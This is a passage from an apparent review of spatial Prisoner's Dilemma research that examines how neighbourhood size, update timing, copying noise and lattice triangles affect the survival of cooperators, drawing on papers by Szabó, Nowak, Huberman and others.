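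On a square lattice, cooperation can do better with eight neighbours than with four. *Cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with two types of players* (Szabó and Szolnoki, 2008) compared z = 4, 8 and 24 under pairwise imitation, with asynchronous updating and grids of at least 400 by 400 in most runs. At b = 1.05 and K = 0.1, cooperators were most common with eight neighbours, less common with four and extinct with 24. This noise level is close to the best one for cooperation with four neighbours, so it did not put the smaller neighbourhood at a disadvantage.

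One proposed explanation for the advantage of eight neighbours is that the lattice then contains overlapping triangles, groups of three players who are all neighbours of each other, which a lattice with four neighbours lacks. The triangles still help with 24 neighbours, but the population is then so close to well-mixed that cooperators die out at this value of the temptation to defect.

The disadvantage of having 24 neighbours disappeared when Szabó and Szolnoki made some players more influential, meaning much more likely to be copied than the rest. When neighbours copy an influential defector, it soon has nobody left to exploit, while an influential cooperator benefits from being copied. With suitable numbers of influential players and a large enough difference in influence, cooperators took over the whole population at b = 1.05 and z = 24. A smaller share of players had to be influential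 in the larger neighbourhood, because each influential player had more neighbours.

### Graded investments

In the models so far, players could only cooperate fully or not at all. Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli (2004), in *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, let players choose how much to invest in each partner. An investment of I lowered the player's own payoff by 0.7I and raised the partner's by 8(1 − e^(−I)). In a well-mixed population, investments fall to zero. On the lattice, players updated one at a time by copying the investment of the highest scorer in view, and small random mutations kept introducing new levels of investment.

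The average investment on a 70-by-70 grid depended on how far the players could reach:

| Radius r | Neighbours z | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | about 1.05 |
| 2 | 24 | close to 1.05 |
| 3 | 48 | about 0.85 |
| 4 | 80 | about 0.6 |
| 5 | 120 | about 0.04 |

Even an investment of 1.05 is less than half of the roughly 2.4 that maximises joint payoffs. Cooperation collapsed at r = 5 although the players began with fairly large investments, and the critical radius was the same on larger grids. On small grids, cooperation could also disappear by chance. With r = 4 on a 30 by 30 grid, the average investment fluctuated so much that it sometimes dropped to zero.

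The front calculation does not predict this collapse. An investment of 1.05 costs 0.74 and gives the partner 5.2, a ratio of about 7, which is well above what a straight front needs to advance against players who invest nothing. Ifti and colleagues suggest that in larger neighbourhoods, players near the edge of a cluster see more successful defectors outside it. Mutations probably contribute too. A mutant who invests slightly less than its neighbours has a lower cost but still benefits from their investments, so it scores higher than they do. Up to eight players can copy it directly at r = 1, and up to 120 at r = 5.

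The number of neighbours at which cooperation collapsed depended on the structure of the network. In networks where a player's neighbours tend to be neighbours of each other, as in human social networks, investment collapsed at about ten times as many neighbours as in random networks. *Extended Pair Approximation of Evolutionary Game on Complex Networks* (Morita, 2008) is consistent with this, because in its approximate equations more clustering of this kind has the same effect as fewer neighbours.

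### Different ranges for playing and learning

Ifti and colleagues gave players one radius for playing and another for learning. The radii could be fractional, so a player with a radius of 1.5, for instance, included each site along the sides of the second ring with a probability of one half. Investment collapsed when the two radii differed by more than about 0.5, whichever was larger. When the learning radius was larger, players could see successful defectors beyond their own partners, and when the playing radius was larger, they met too many defectors.

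This conflicts with the model by Eshel, Sansone and Shaked, in which cooperation wins if players observe many others before imitating one. The front calculation agrees with that model. If players learn within a radius s and play within a radius r, with s ≤ r + 1, straight fronts advance under imitate-the-best when b is below (r + s)/r − 1/[r(2r + 1)]. For r = 1, increasing s from 1 to 2 raises this limit from 5/3 to 8/3, because defectors can see the successful cooperators deeper inside the cluster.

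The disagreement most likely arises because a front calculation with two fixed strategies leaves out mutation. In a population that keeps producing players who invest slightly less, letting players see further also helps those players' strategies spread. Ifti and colleagues tested only one pair of cost and benefit functions in these runs, so their figure of 0.5 may not hold in other games. When they let both radii evolve along with the investments, the radii moved towards each other and investment stayed considerable.

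### More partners, less noise

In many studies, adding neighbours also lowers the effective noise. Under pairwise imitation, doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving the noise K. When scores are summed over games, doubling the number of neighbours z also halves the effective noise, because the same difference in average payoff per game produces twice the difference in total score.

Suppose that K = 0.5 and that a neighbour earns 0.05 less per game. With four neighbours, the total difference is 0.2 and a player copies the worse strategy 40 per cent of the time. With 24 neighbours, the total difference is 1.2 and the player copies it only 8 per cent of the time. If an experiment compares z = 4 with z = 24 using total payoffs and the same K, the noise is much lower at z = 24, so the result could be due to either the number of neighbours or the noise.

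Szabó and Szolnoki avoided this by dividing scores by z. *Integrating neighborhoods in the evaluation of fitness promotes cooperation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2010) used summed scores with K fixed at 0.1, and also found that the critical temptation was highest for a neighbourhood of intermediate size. The advantage of an intermediate neighbourhood is thus not just a result of how the scores were counted. In the 2010 model, though, the smallest neighbourhoods did best when a player's success depended heavily on its neighbours' average score as well as its own.

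Using average payoffs also affects the comparison. Each row of cooperators makes up a smaller share of a larger neighbourhood, so a cooperator gains less by standing one row deeper in a cluster. Near a straight front, moving back one row raises a cooperator's average payoff by 3/8 when r = 1 but only by 11/120 when r = 5. If K stays fixed, noise masks this smaller gain more easily. Measuring the critical temptation at many noise levels for each z gives a fairer comparison. At low noise, cooperators can survive at some temptations above 1 even with 24 neighbours, according to Szabó and Szolnoki, but at very high noise no neighbourhood helps them.

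Whether payoffs are summed or averaged can reverse the effect of adding neighbours. In scale-free networks, a few players have very many connections and most have few. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014), which starts with rare cooperators, reports that as the average number of neighbours rises, cooperation decreases with summed payoffs but increases with averaged ones. This difference arises partly because summing gives well-connected players an advantage that averaging removes. The size of the reversal is therefore weak evidence about lattices, where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

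More recent work accounts for this problem. *Cooperation in regular lattices* (2022) compares lattices in a public goods game, where players pay into a common pot that is multiplied and shared out. One of the effects it reports appears only when the multiplication factor is divided by the number of connections. *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (2026) varies the neighbourhood size while keeping z/K at 40.

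That study still finds effects in both directions. Its players choose the best reply to their neighbours' current moves instead of imitating, and they can also give up some payoff for an individual solution that protects them alone. With few neighbours, cooperation can emerge even when the individual solution reduces a player's payoff only slightly, but only if the benefit of cooperating is large. With many neighbours, the share of cooperators often ends up higher. Since these players do not copy anyone, the mechanism must differ from the one in Nowak and May's model.

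### Neighbourhoods that change

In some models, players can also change how many partners they have. Liu, Guo and Li (2022), in *Trading Payoffs to Enlarged Neighborhoods*, started everyone with four neighbours on a 50-by-50 grid. Any player whose accumulated payoff reached a set amount gave up that amount and had eight neighbours in the next round. Players played a donation game with c = 1 and copied the highest scorer.

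When the price of having eight neighbours instead of four was low, nearly everyone could afford it, and with B = 2.5 cooperators died out. At a price of 7, some cooperators survived in clusters whose inner members had eight neighbours and whose outer members had four. Defectors around a cluster could still afford eight neighbours, and this stopped the cluster from growing. At a price of 10, these defectors could not keep paying, and the clusters grew. A high price did not help cooperators under pairwise imitation, probably because random copying breaks up the ring of defectors anyway.

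In another version, the larger neighbourhood had twelve players instead of eight, and cooperation did not generally decrease. This is consistent with the finding that straight fronts can withstand wide neighbourhoods under imitate-the-best, although the price and the accumulated savings make this model hard to compare with others. *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices* (2025) also cites earlier public goods studies in which cooperation increased when neighbourhoods differed between players. Comparisons that give every player the same z can miss such effects.

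### The long-range limit

A spatial game should behave more like a well-mixed one as neighbourhoods grow. In *Deterministic equations for stochastic spatial evolutionary games*, Hwang, Katsoulakis and Rey-Bellet (2013) proved a precise version of this for a large class of update rules, including imitation. In their model, each player interacts with a substantial part of the population, with a strength that depends on distance. Total interaction strength stays fixed as the population grows, so payoffs behave like averages.

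Hwang and colleagues showed that, as the population becomes infinitely large, the share of players using each strategy at each place follows a deterministic equation over any fixed period. If everyone interacts equally strongly with everyone else, this becomes the well-mixed equation. If nearby players matter more, location can still affect the outcome even though each player has infinitely many partners. In coordination games, where players do best by matching each other, Hwang and colleagues found fronts that travel across space, and under imitation they saw regions with different strategies persist.

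The starting arrangement therefore matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If cooperators are scattered at random, every place has the same share of them in the limit, so every player faces the same mixture and the share of cooperators declines exactly as in a well-mixed population. If cooperators start in large blocks, their share differs from place to place, and the well-mixed equation no longer applies. The theorem covers only a fixed period of time, so it does not prove that cooperators in a finite population must eventually die out.

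Simulated populations can behave as if they were well mixed even when each player interacts with only a small part of the population, as in the collapse of investment at 120 neighbours. *The evolution of cooperation in a mobile population on random networks* (Erovenko and Broom, 2023) studied players who moved around a network and played a public goods game with those they met. The shape of the network affected cooperation only if places had few connections on average. Above a threshold that varied between types of network, the results matched those for a network in which every place was connected to every other, even though there were far fewer connections.

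The change can also be abrupt. In *Critical transition induced by neighbourhood size in evolutionary spatial games* (Zanette, 2011), players on a line imitated successful neighbours with some noise. With small neighbourhoods, one strategy took over completely, but beyond a critical size both persisted. Near that size, the transition followed the same statistical laws as the extinction of an epidemic in simple models of infection. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both strategies in Zanette's game coexist in a well-mixed population, so larger neighbourhoods, which bring the game closer to that case, preserved a strategy that would otherwise have died out.

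## Mistakes and timing in the Nowak and May model

In Nowak and May's model, players never misjudge who scored highest and all switch strategy at the same time, whereas real animals and people make mistakes and act at different times. A year after the model appeared, two critics reported that cooperators died out if players switched strategy one at a time. The dispute that followed lasted until 1996 and was mostly about the value of b.

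### Five ways to add chance

Researchers have loosened the rules of imitate-the-best in several ways, which stand for different things in the world:

| Change | What a player does | What it could represent |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Occasionally picks cooperation or defection at random | Mutation or experiment |
| Missed update | Keeps its strategy for a round, whatever its neighbours scored | Habit, late news, breeding out of season |
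| Slip | Occasionally defects although it is a cooperator | Carelessness, or being unable to help |
| Payoff-weighted copying | Usually copies a high scorer, sometimes a lower one | Luck in reproduction, poor information |
| Random order | Revises its strategy alone, while all others stand still | The absence of a common season or clock |

Random choice can bring back a strategy that has died out, and a slip can bring back defection. The other three changes affect only when players copy and whom they copy.

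Random choice is equally likely to produce a cooperator or a defector, but the defectors have a larger effect. At b = 1.85, a lone cooperator among defectors disappears at the next update, whereas a lone defector among cooperators is copied by all eight neighbours. Slips into defection therefore cause most of the damage to cooperation that random choice causes.

For payoff-weighted copying, Grilo and Correia (2007), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, give the rule that Nowak and his colleagues had used. A player looks at its own score and those of its neighbours, raises each to the power m, and cooperates next with probability

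(sum of the cooperators' scores^m) / (sum of all scores^m).

If m is infinite, the rule is imitate-the-best. If m = 1, a player who scored twice as much is twice as likely to be copied. At b = 1.85, again with self-interaction, a defector on a straight front has three cooperating neighbours who earn 6 each, while it and the defectors on either side earn 5.55 each. It is certain to become a cooperator under imitate-the-best, but the chance is 99.96 per cent at m = 100, 69 per cent at m = 10 and 52 per cent at m = 1.

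Random order can also be implemented in more than one way. The program in *Robustness and fragility* shuffles the players and lets each revise once per round. Other programs repeatedly pick a player at random from the whole population. After as many picks as there are players, about 37 per cent of the players have not had a turn, while others have had several.

### One player at a time

Huberman and Glance objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993) that natural social systems seldom have a global clock. Players act at different times, often on old or imperfect information, and a simulation that updates all players at once may produce patterns that don't occur in reality.

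To test whether timing matters, Huberman and Glance placed one defector at the centre of a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators with fixed edges. Each player played its eight neighbours and itself. When all players updated at once, the simulation reproduced one of Nowak and May's symmetrical, carpet-like patterns after 217 generations. Huberman and Glance then made the time steps so short that at most one player could update in each, by copying the player with the highest current score in its neighbourhood. Within about a hundred generations, every player was a defector. Other starting states with at least one defector gave the same result.

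Huberman and Glance do not state the value of b. It must have been above 9/5, because at lower values a single defector does not spread beyond its first eight converts. The carpet pattern implies that it was also below 2. Their experiment was therefore in the range of mutual invasion, where cooperators gain along straight fronts and defectors gain at corners.

They also tried letting players act one at a time on out-of-date scores. More cooperation survived when the delay was longer, but the behaviour still differed from that under synchronous updating. Synchronous updating also involves such a delay, since all players respond to scores from before anyone moved.

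### Why taking turns hurts cooperators

A straight front of cooperators advances because the whole row of defectors opposite switches at once. Suppose that b = 1.85 and only one defector has switched. The defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators instead of three, so their scores rise from 5.55 to 7.4. Their highest-scoring cooperating neighbours earn 7, so they keep defecting. The new cooperator earns only 4 and has neighbouring defectors that earn 7.4, so it switches back at its next turn and the front does not advance.

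The neighbouring defectors follow the first one only if 4b < 7, or b < 7/4. With synchronous updating, the limit on b is 2. Without self-interaction, the limits are 3/2 and, with synchronous updating, 5/3.

Defectors can advance without such coordination. At b = 1.85, a defector at the corner of its block outscores every cooperator. The first neighbouring cooperator to update becomes a defector that also touches at least five cooperators, so the advance continues. Sequential updating at b = 1.85 therefore stops cooperators from advancing along straight fronts, while defectors still advance at corners.

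Updating players one at a time can destroy small clusters of cooperators as well. A two-by-two block of cooperators grows to four by four if all the defectors around it switch together. If just one defector directly beside the block switches first, two of the remaining defectors have three cooperating neighbours each and earn 5.55, while no cooperator earns more than 5. Three of the four original cooperators are next to at least one of these two defectors, and any of them will defect if it updates next.

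These calculations also suggest why delayed scores helped cooperation. After a neighbouring defector has switched to cooperation, a defector that uses old scores still compares its own 5.55 with a cooperator's 6, so it switches too.

### The reply of 1994

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May answered in 1994 with two papers that varied the rules much more widely. *More Spatial Games* compared deterministic with stochastic copying, discrete with continuous time, and regular with random arrangements of players. According to Szabó and Fáth, the arrangements included triangular and cubic lattices, and sites scattered at random over a rectangle, where players interacted with everyone within a given distance. Cooperation could persist with some randomness of this kind, so it did not depend on a perfectly regular square grid.

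The reply conceded part of the point about timing. According to Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, it said that synchronous and asynchronous updating gave similar results at some values of b, and that cooperators could survive under both, but that the two led to different final states when b lay between 1.8 and 2. Saif and Gade's own simulations agree. Cooperators and defectors coexisted for b from 1 to 1.8, whatever the timing.

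Grilo and Correia point out that the evidence in the 1994 reply consisted of snapshots of the grid, which show that cooperators were still present but make it difficult to tell how much a change in timing had reduced their numbers.

*More Spatial Games* also concluded more generally that a strategy can steadily approach extinction even though its average payoff is higher. A two-by-two block of cooperators in a large field of defectors gives a simple example. Without self-interaction and with b = 1.85, each cooperator earns 3 and almost every defector earns 0. But the eight defectors directly beside the block earn 3.7, and because players copy only their neighbours, the cooperators all switch. The average payoffs that decide the outcome in a well-mixed population can therefore be misleading in a spatial one.

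### The exchange of 1996

Mukherji, Rajan and Slagle renewed the criticism in *Nature* in 1996. They kept most of the original model but added small errors. *Robustness and fragility* credits them with finding that cooperation at Nowak and May's usual setting disappears if only about 15 per cent of the population fail to synchronise. They also pointed out that random choice has an even stronger effect. In the textbook's own runs at b = 1.85, a 4 per cent chance of choosing at random cut the share of cooperators from about 32 to 15 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance left only 3 per cent, most of whom cooperated only by chance.

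Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in the same issue with *Robustness of cooperation* (1996). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reported similar behaviour under a variety of errors, provided that the temptation was lower than in the error-free model and the error rate stayed below a threshold.

A lower temptation to defect (b) keeps the damage from a single mistake local. At b = 1.85, one mistaken defector starts a group of defectors that keeps growing from its corners, while at b = 1.3 the group only alternates between one defector and nine. If mistakes are frequent, however, several such groups can overlap before they shrink, which is one reason to expect a threshold in the mistake rate.

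Both sides were partly right, but they were defending different claims. Nowak and his colleagues showed that spatial structure can sustain cooperation over some range of temptations without exact timing or faultless copying. This refuted the broader suggestion that Huberman and Glance's result cast doubt on territoriality as an aid to cooperation. Huberman and Glance had tested only one setting of the payoffs.

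The critics showed that cooperation disappears under small changes to the model at the parameter values that had made it famous. The characteristic share of cooperators at those values, about 0.318, occurs only for b between 1.8 and 2. Huberman and Glance had questioned whether this share was a universal constant, and the reply did not successfully defend the original result on that point.

### How much simultaneity is enough?

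Saif and Gade studied the range between synchronous updating and updating one player at a time. In each round, every player revised with probability p, so p = 1 is synchronous and a very small p amounts to revising one at a time. They used eight neighbours, self-interaction, fixed edges and b = 1.83, and usually started with 70 per cent cooperators.

Cooperation collapsed at a sharp threshold as p fell. On a grid of 60 by 60, the share of cooperators levelled off at p = 0.905 but dropped to zero at p = 0.8925. In a narrow range just below the threshold, cooperators could last for as long as 100 million rounds before they died out. Further below it, they died out about as quickly as when players revised one at a time, so a population in which 80 per cent of players revise together behaves like one with no synchrony. The textbook's figure of 15 per cent is consistent with this result, because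 it corresponds to p = 0.85, which is below the threshold.

The threshold is so strict because a single latecomer can earn a high score. When a row of defectors switches and one of them misses the update, the latecomer has three cooperators in front of it and one on either side, so it earns 5b. With p = 0.9, one in ten defectors along the front is late in each round. If b is above 9/5, 5b is more than 9, the most that any cooperator can earn, and all five cooperators copy the latecomer when they next revise. If b is below 9/5, each of the five can normally still see a cooperator who earns 9, and none of them switches. Cooperators therefore start to copy latecomers at exactly the value of b above which Saif and Gade found that timing decides whether cooperators survive.

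This result is a problem for a biological defence of the original model. Nowak and his colleagues argued that discrete time suits many species, which interact in one phase and reproduce in the next. *Effects of Space in 2 × 2 Games* (2002) similarly associates synchronous updating with non-overlapping generations and asynchronous updating with overlapping ones. Annual plants might fit synchronous updating, but a shared breeding season would not be enough to justify the model at b = 1.83 if more than about a tenth of the sites were left out each year.

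Grilo and Correia consider both full synchrony and no synchrony artificial. Interactions take time, so many can be under way at once, and their results are not immediately available to others. It is equally implausible that exactly one player in a large population acts at each moment. Partial synchrony is probably more realistic for most animals and people, and at these temptations it leads to the same result as no synchrony unless the synchrony is nearly complete.

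### When copying is also imprecise

The harm from asynchronous updating depends on how strictly players copy the best. Grilo and Correia varied both on a grid of 80 by 80 players with joined edges and no self-interaction. They tried ten values of b between 1.02 and 1.7, eight values of m from infinity down to 1, and ten rates of synchrony from 1 to 0.1, and ran each combination 30 times.

When players nearly always copied the highest scorer, cooperation generally fell if fewer players revised at the same time. As they copied the highest scorer less reliably, this effect reversed. Testing only the two extremes of synchrony could miss a large effect between them. At m = 8 and b = 1.35, the share of cooperators was almost the same at full synchrony and at a synchrony rate of 0.1, but it differed by 23 percentage points between full synchrony and a rate of 0.5.

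They repeated the runs on networks with some or all of the links between neighbours replaced by random ones. When every link was random, a lower rate of synchrony reduced cooperation in only one combination, exact copying with b = 1.02. A random network has no straight fronts to disrupt, so this result supports the explanation that asynchronous updating reduces cooperation by disrupting such fronts.

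Grilo and Correia ran related simulations for *Instability in Spatial Evolutionary Games* and counted how often players changed strategy after the share of cooperators had settled. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with exact or nearly exact copying, players changed strategy less often as synchrony fell, as one would expect if fronts stop moving back and forth. When copying was much less exact, timing had no direct influence on the number of changes, which depended on the share of cooperators. The number was highest when that share was close to one half, because players then had the most neighbours with the opposite strategy.

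Imprecise copying removes the advantage of synchrony because it makes a straight front ragged even when all the defectors on it revise together. At m = 10, almost a third of them fail to switch. It is less clear why asynchronous updating should then help cooperators. One possibility is that two neighbours who revise together can swap strategies by copying each other, which breaks up clusters. If they revise in turn, they both have the same strategy once the first has copied the second, so they cannot swap.

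### A comparison at eight neighbours

Szabó and Fáth compared synchronous and random sequential updating over a range of temptations, on a square lattice with eight neighbours and no self-interaction. Players used imitate-the-best with synchronous updating, and pairwise imitation with very little noise (K = 0.03) with random sequential updating.

Cooperators died out at a lower temptation in the sequential version. Szabó and Fáth attribute this to irregular fronts, which favour defectors. At low temptations, however, cooperators did better in the sequential version, because it could eliminate solitary defectors that persist for ever under the deterministic rule.

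They illustrate how such defectors move using values of b between 7/8 and 1, just outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. A lone defector there earns more than the cooperators next to it but less than a cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours. Under imitate-the-best, it stays where it is and nobody copies it. Under sequential pairwise imitation, a neighbour may compare itself with the defector alone and copy it. The two defectors then reduce each other's earnings, and one of them soon becomes a cooperator again. If the original defector switches, defection has moved by one site. Defectors wander across the grid in this way, and when two of them meet, one is likely to disappear. Occasionally one splits into two, so whether defection dies out depends on whether defectors disappear more often than they split.

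With sequential updating, the final proportions of cooperators and defectors also no longer depended on the starting state. Every sequential run ended in full cooperation, full defection or a mixture.

But the comparison changes the copying rule as well as the timing, so it cannot show how much of the earlier extinction is due to timing alone. Pairwise imitation itself hinders an advancing front of cooperators. Suppose that one defector on a straight front has just become a cooperator, with b below 3/2 and no self-interaction. Under imitate-the-best it remains a cooperator, because the highest score in its neighbourhood belongs to a cooperator. Under pairwise imitation it compares its score with that of only one of its eight neighbours. Two of them are defectors who earn more than it does, so it has about a one-in-four chance of turning back each time it revises, even though nearby cooperators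 earn more than those defectors.

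## Noise in pairwise imitation

Pairwise imitation makes it hard for cooperators to advance, even when nobody makes mistakes. But on a square lattice with four neighbours, cooperators survive only if players make some mistakes.

In 2005, Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, measured the critical temptation at many levels of noise K. Their players did not play against themselves and revised one at a time in random order, on grids of 400 by 400 to 2,000 by 2,000. The critical temptation was highest at about K = 0.32 and fell towards 1, its value in a well-mixed population, as K went to zero or grew very large. Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009), in *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*, put the highest value at 1.078. Simulations of the same model give the other values in the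 table:

| Noise K | Critical temptation |
|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 1 |
| 0.084 | 1.03 |
| about 0.32 | 1.078 |
| 0.4 | 1.0728 |
| 1.151 | 1.03 |
| growing without limit | 1 |

If the temptation b is 1.03, cooperators survive only when the noise K is between 0.084 and 1.151. Even at the noise level that favours them most, they die out once a defector earns 8 per cent more from a cooperator than another cooperator would. By contrast, under imitate-the-best with eight neighbours, straight fronts of cooperators advanced at temptations up to 5/3.

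### Why moderate noise helps

Payoffs at the edge of a cluster show the effect of noise. Suppose a large block of cooperators has an unfinished row along one side. The last cooperator in that row has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2. The defector next to it in the row also has two cooperating neighbours, so it earns 2b. One of them is the cooperator directly behind the defector, in the finished row, which earns 3.

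Without noise, and with b between 1 and 3/2, the defector switches only if it compares itself with the cooperator that earns 3, which happens with probability 1/4 each time it revises. The last cooperator in the row switches only if it compares itself with the defector next in line, which happens with the same probability. The row is therefore as likely to shrink as to grow.

At K = 0.3 and b = 1.05, the gap between payoffs of 2 and 2.1 hardly matters, so the defector copies the last cooperator 42 per cent of the time when it compares payoffs with that cooperator. The gap between 2.1 and 3 still matters a lot. The defector's overall probability of switching is 34 per cent and the last cooperator's is 16 per cent, so the row grows about twice as often as it shrinks. At K = 10 neither gap matters much, and the probabilities are almost equal again, at 25.5 and 24.5 per cent.

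Moderate noise thus obscures the small payoff advantage that defectors get from the temptation, but not the larger advantage of having one more cooperating neighbour. At very low noise, the small advantage determines which player is imitated whenever the two have equal numbers of cooperating neighbours. Wu and Holme (2009), in *Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma*, add that the highest scorers along a front are defectors with three cooperating neighbours, who earn 3b. Without noise, every cooperator on the front that compares its payoff with that of one of these defectors copies it.

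### The same lattice with self-interaction

Self-interaction changes both the size of the critical temptation and how it depends on noise. In Szabó and Tőke's original model, which included self-interaction, cooperators with four neighbours and K = 0.1 survived up to b = 1.847, whereas without it they die out at a temptation only slightly above 1.03. The difference is large because self-interaction gives a cooperator one extra point, and it can earn at most 4 from its neighbours.

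Raising the noise K from 0.1 to 0.5 in that model lowered the critical temptation to 1.664, so more noise did not help cooperators. In the unfinished row, self-interaction raises the last cooperator's score to 3. This exceeds 2b when b is below 3/2, so cooperators do not need noise to offset a lower score.

With self-interaction and K = 0.5, cooperators took over completely when the temptation b was below 1.269. Without self-interaction, they do so on this lattice only if b is below 1, where the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

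Noise also smooths out the jumps at break points. At K = 0.1, Szabó and Tőke still saw steps in the share of cooperators near b = 4/3 and b = 3/2, but at higher noise the share changed gradually.

### Different graphs with four neighbours

Cooperation can respond differently to noise on lattices with the same number of neighbours per player. Szabó and colleagues compared the square lattice with two others on which everyone also has four neighbours. In one, players form groups of four who are all neighbours of each other, and each player has a single link to another group. The other is the kagome lattice, which is made of triangles that meet at their corners, so every player belongs to two triangles.

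In 2006, Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, in *Cooperation in noisy case*, added two random graphs. The first has links placed at random and therefore hardly any triangles or other short loops. The second consists of triangles that meet at their corners, as on the kagome lattice, but in a random arrangement. The table also includes a ring on which players have two neighbours on either side, and gives each graph's clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a player's neighbours who are also neighbours of each other:

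| Graph with z = 4 | Triangles | Clustering coefficient | Critical temptation as K approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | none | 0 | 1 |
| Random graph | hardly any | about 0 | 1 |
| Linked groups of four | only inside each group | 1/2 | 1 |
| Kagome lattice | connected throughout | 1/3 | 3/2 |
| Random graph of triangles | connected throughout | 1/3 | 3/2 |
| Ring with second neighbours | connected throughout | 1/2 | 1 |

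On the kagome lattice and the random graph of triangles, the critical temptation is highest when there is no noise and falls steadily as noise increases. The random graph without triangles behaves much like the square lattice, and its critical temptation is highest at a noise level of about 0.37.

The clustering coefficient does not explain these differences, since the two most clustered graphs both lose cooperation at low noise. In the linked groups, cooperation cannot spread from one group to the next. Four cooperators in a group earn 3 each from one another, so a defector linked to one of them will copy it. But the new cooperator then earns only 1, while each of the three defectors in its own group earns b from it. None of these defectors will copy the new cooperator without noise, and it will copy any of them.

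### How cooperation spreads through triangles

Vukov and colleagues explain the advantage of triangles that meet at their corners by following a single triangle of cooperators among defectors. Each of the three cooperators earns 2. The defectors next to them earn b and all other defectors earn nothing, so at low noise the most likely change is that a neighbouring defector copies a cooperator.

The new cooperator forms a second triangle with the cooperator at the shared corner and one remaining defector. The new cooperator has one cooperating neighbour, so it earns 1. The cooperator at the corner now earns 3. The remaining defector touches two cooperators, so it earns 2b. If b is below 3/2, that defector can still copy the cooperator at the corner, and the second triangle then consists entirely of cooperators.

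The new cooperator is more likely to return to defection before the second triangle is complete, because three of its four neighbours are defectors who earn more than it does, whereas the remaining defector has only one neighbour it would copy. If nothing else changes nearby, the second triangle is completed first in one case out of four. But a failed attempt leaves the first triangle intact, so the process can repeat until an attempt succeeds.

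On a graph without short loops, repeated attempts do not help a cluster of cooperators grow if there is no noise. A new cooperator at the tip of the cluster earns 1, and the three defectors beyond it earn b each. None of the three will copy it, so the cluster can never reach more than one step beyond its original cooperators. Its tips keep reverting to defection, and it eventually disappears. With noise, at b = 1.05 and K = 0.3, a defector that compares its payoff with the tip's copies the tip 46 per cent of the time, so the cluster can grow further.

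Cooperators cannot take over the whole population on networks of triangles. Where two branches of a growing cluster meet, a defector between them can exploit cooperators on both sides. A defector that touches three cooperators earns 3b, enough to convert the cooperator at a shared corner. Branches meet often on the kagome lattice because its triangles form rings of six. On the random graph of triangles, short rings are rare, so branches of the same cluster hardly ever meet, though separate clusters still obstruct each other. Cooperation therefore does better there than on the kagome lattice.

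Wu and Holme used a similar argument to estimate the fraction of players who cooperate. At low noise, many cooperators on the kagome lattice live in isolated clusters of five, each formed by two triangles with a common corner. Such a cluster has eight defecting neighbours and shares another fourteen sites with clusters further away. Counting each shared site as half gives a cooperator fraction of 5/(5 + 8 + 7), or one quarter. In simulations at K = 0.01, the fraction was 0.256 and stayed at about that level over a wide range of temptations before cooperators died out near b = 1.5.

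At higher noise, triangles matter less and loops of any length hinder cooperation. Above about K = 0.4, the random graph without triangles had the highest critical temptation of the four graphs that Vukov and colleagues compared.

### Testing the triangle conjecture

Szabó and colleagues conjectured that, under this copying rule, cooperation survives as K approaches 0 only if overlapping triangles span the whole system. In their early results for other graphs, cooperation survived on the triangular lattice and on the square lattice with eight neighbours, which both meet this condition. It died out on the honeycomb lattice (z = 3) and the simple cubic lattice (z = 6), which contain no triangles.

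They also list the body-centred cubic lattice with eight neighbours among the graphs that have spanning triangles and maintain cooperation. This is puzzling because that lattice has no triangles. A player's eight neighbours sit at the corners of a cube around it, and the corners are further from each other than from the centre, so no two of them are nearest neighbours. Either this lattice is a counterexample to the conjecture, or the simulations used additional links or a different lattice.

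On a ring where players are linked to their first and second neighbours, any three consecutive players form a triangle, and each triangle overlaps the next along the entire ring. Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2008), in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Newman-Watts networks*, simulated 100,000 to a million players on such rings and found that the critical temptation still fell to 1 as K went to 0, so spanning triangles are not enough to keep it above 1. They attribute this to the ring being one-dimensional, since advancing fronts cannot get around each other.

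The 2005 paper had already named this ring as an exception and limited its conjecture to lattices of two or more dimensions and to random graphs. The ring is therefore consistent with the conjecture as stated, but it shows that spanning triangles are not sufficient by themselves. The low-noise limit is also hard to establish, because these simulations take longer to settle as K falls.

The ring is also unusual in that cooperators and defectors no longer coexist when the noise K is above about 0.15. Everyone ends up cooperating below the critical temptation and defecting above it. At a temptation of b = 1.03, increasing the noise from zero produces only defectors at first, then a mixture from K = 0.079, then only cooperators, and finally only defectors again.

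Vukov and colleagues then added random links to the ring, limiting each player to five neighbours and adjusting payoffs for the number of games. Even a few extra links restored coexistence at all the noise levels they studied, because clusters could now get around each other. For cooperation to survive as K approached 0, the number of added links had to exceed roughly 4 per cent of the original number, with an uncertainty of about 2 percentage points.

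### More than one best noise level

The critical temptation shows whether any cooperators survive, but not how many. When Wu and Holme measured their share, they found that the graph with more cooperators depended on the temptation. At K = 0.3 and b = 1.1, the square lattice with eight neighbours had more cooperators than the kagome lattice, but at higher temptations the kagome lattice had more. At K = 0.01, cooperators survived up to about b = 1.5 on the kagome lattice and 1.2 on the square lattice.

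On graphs with spanning triangles, cooperation can also peak at two noise levels. On the kagome lattice, Szolnoki and colleagues found that for b between 1 and about 1.18, the share of cooperators had one peak near K = 0 and a higher one at moderate noise. For b above about 1.18, only the peak near zero remained. They interpret the pattern as the sum of two effects, with triangles supporting cooperation at low noise and moderate noise helping it as on other lattices. The moderate-noise effect disappears first as the temptation b rises.

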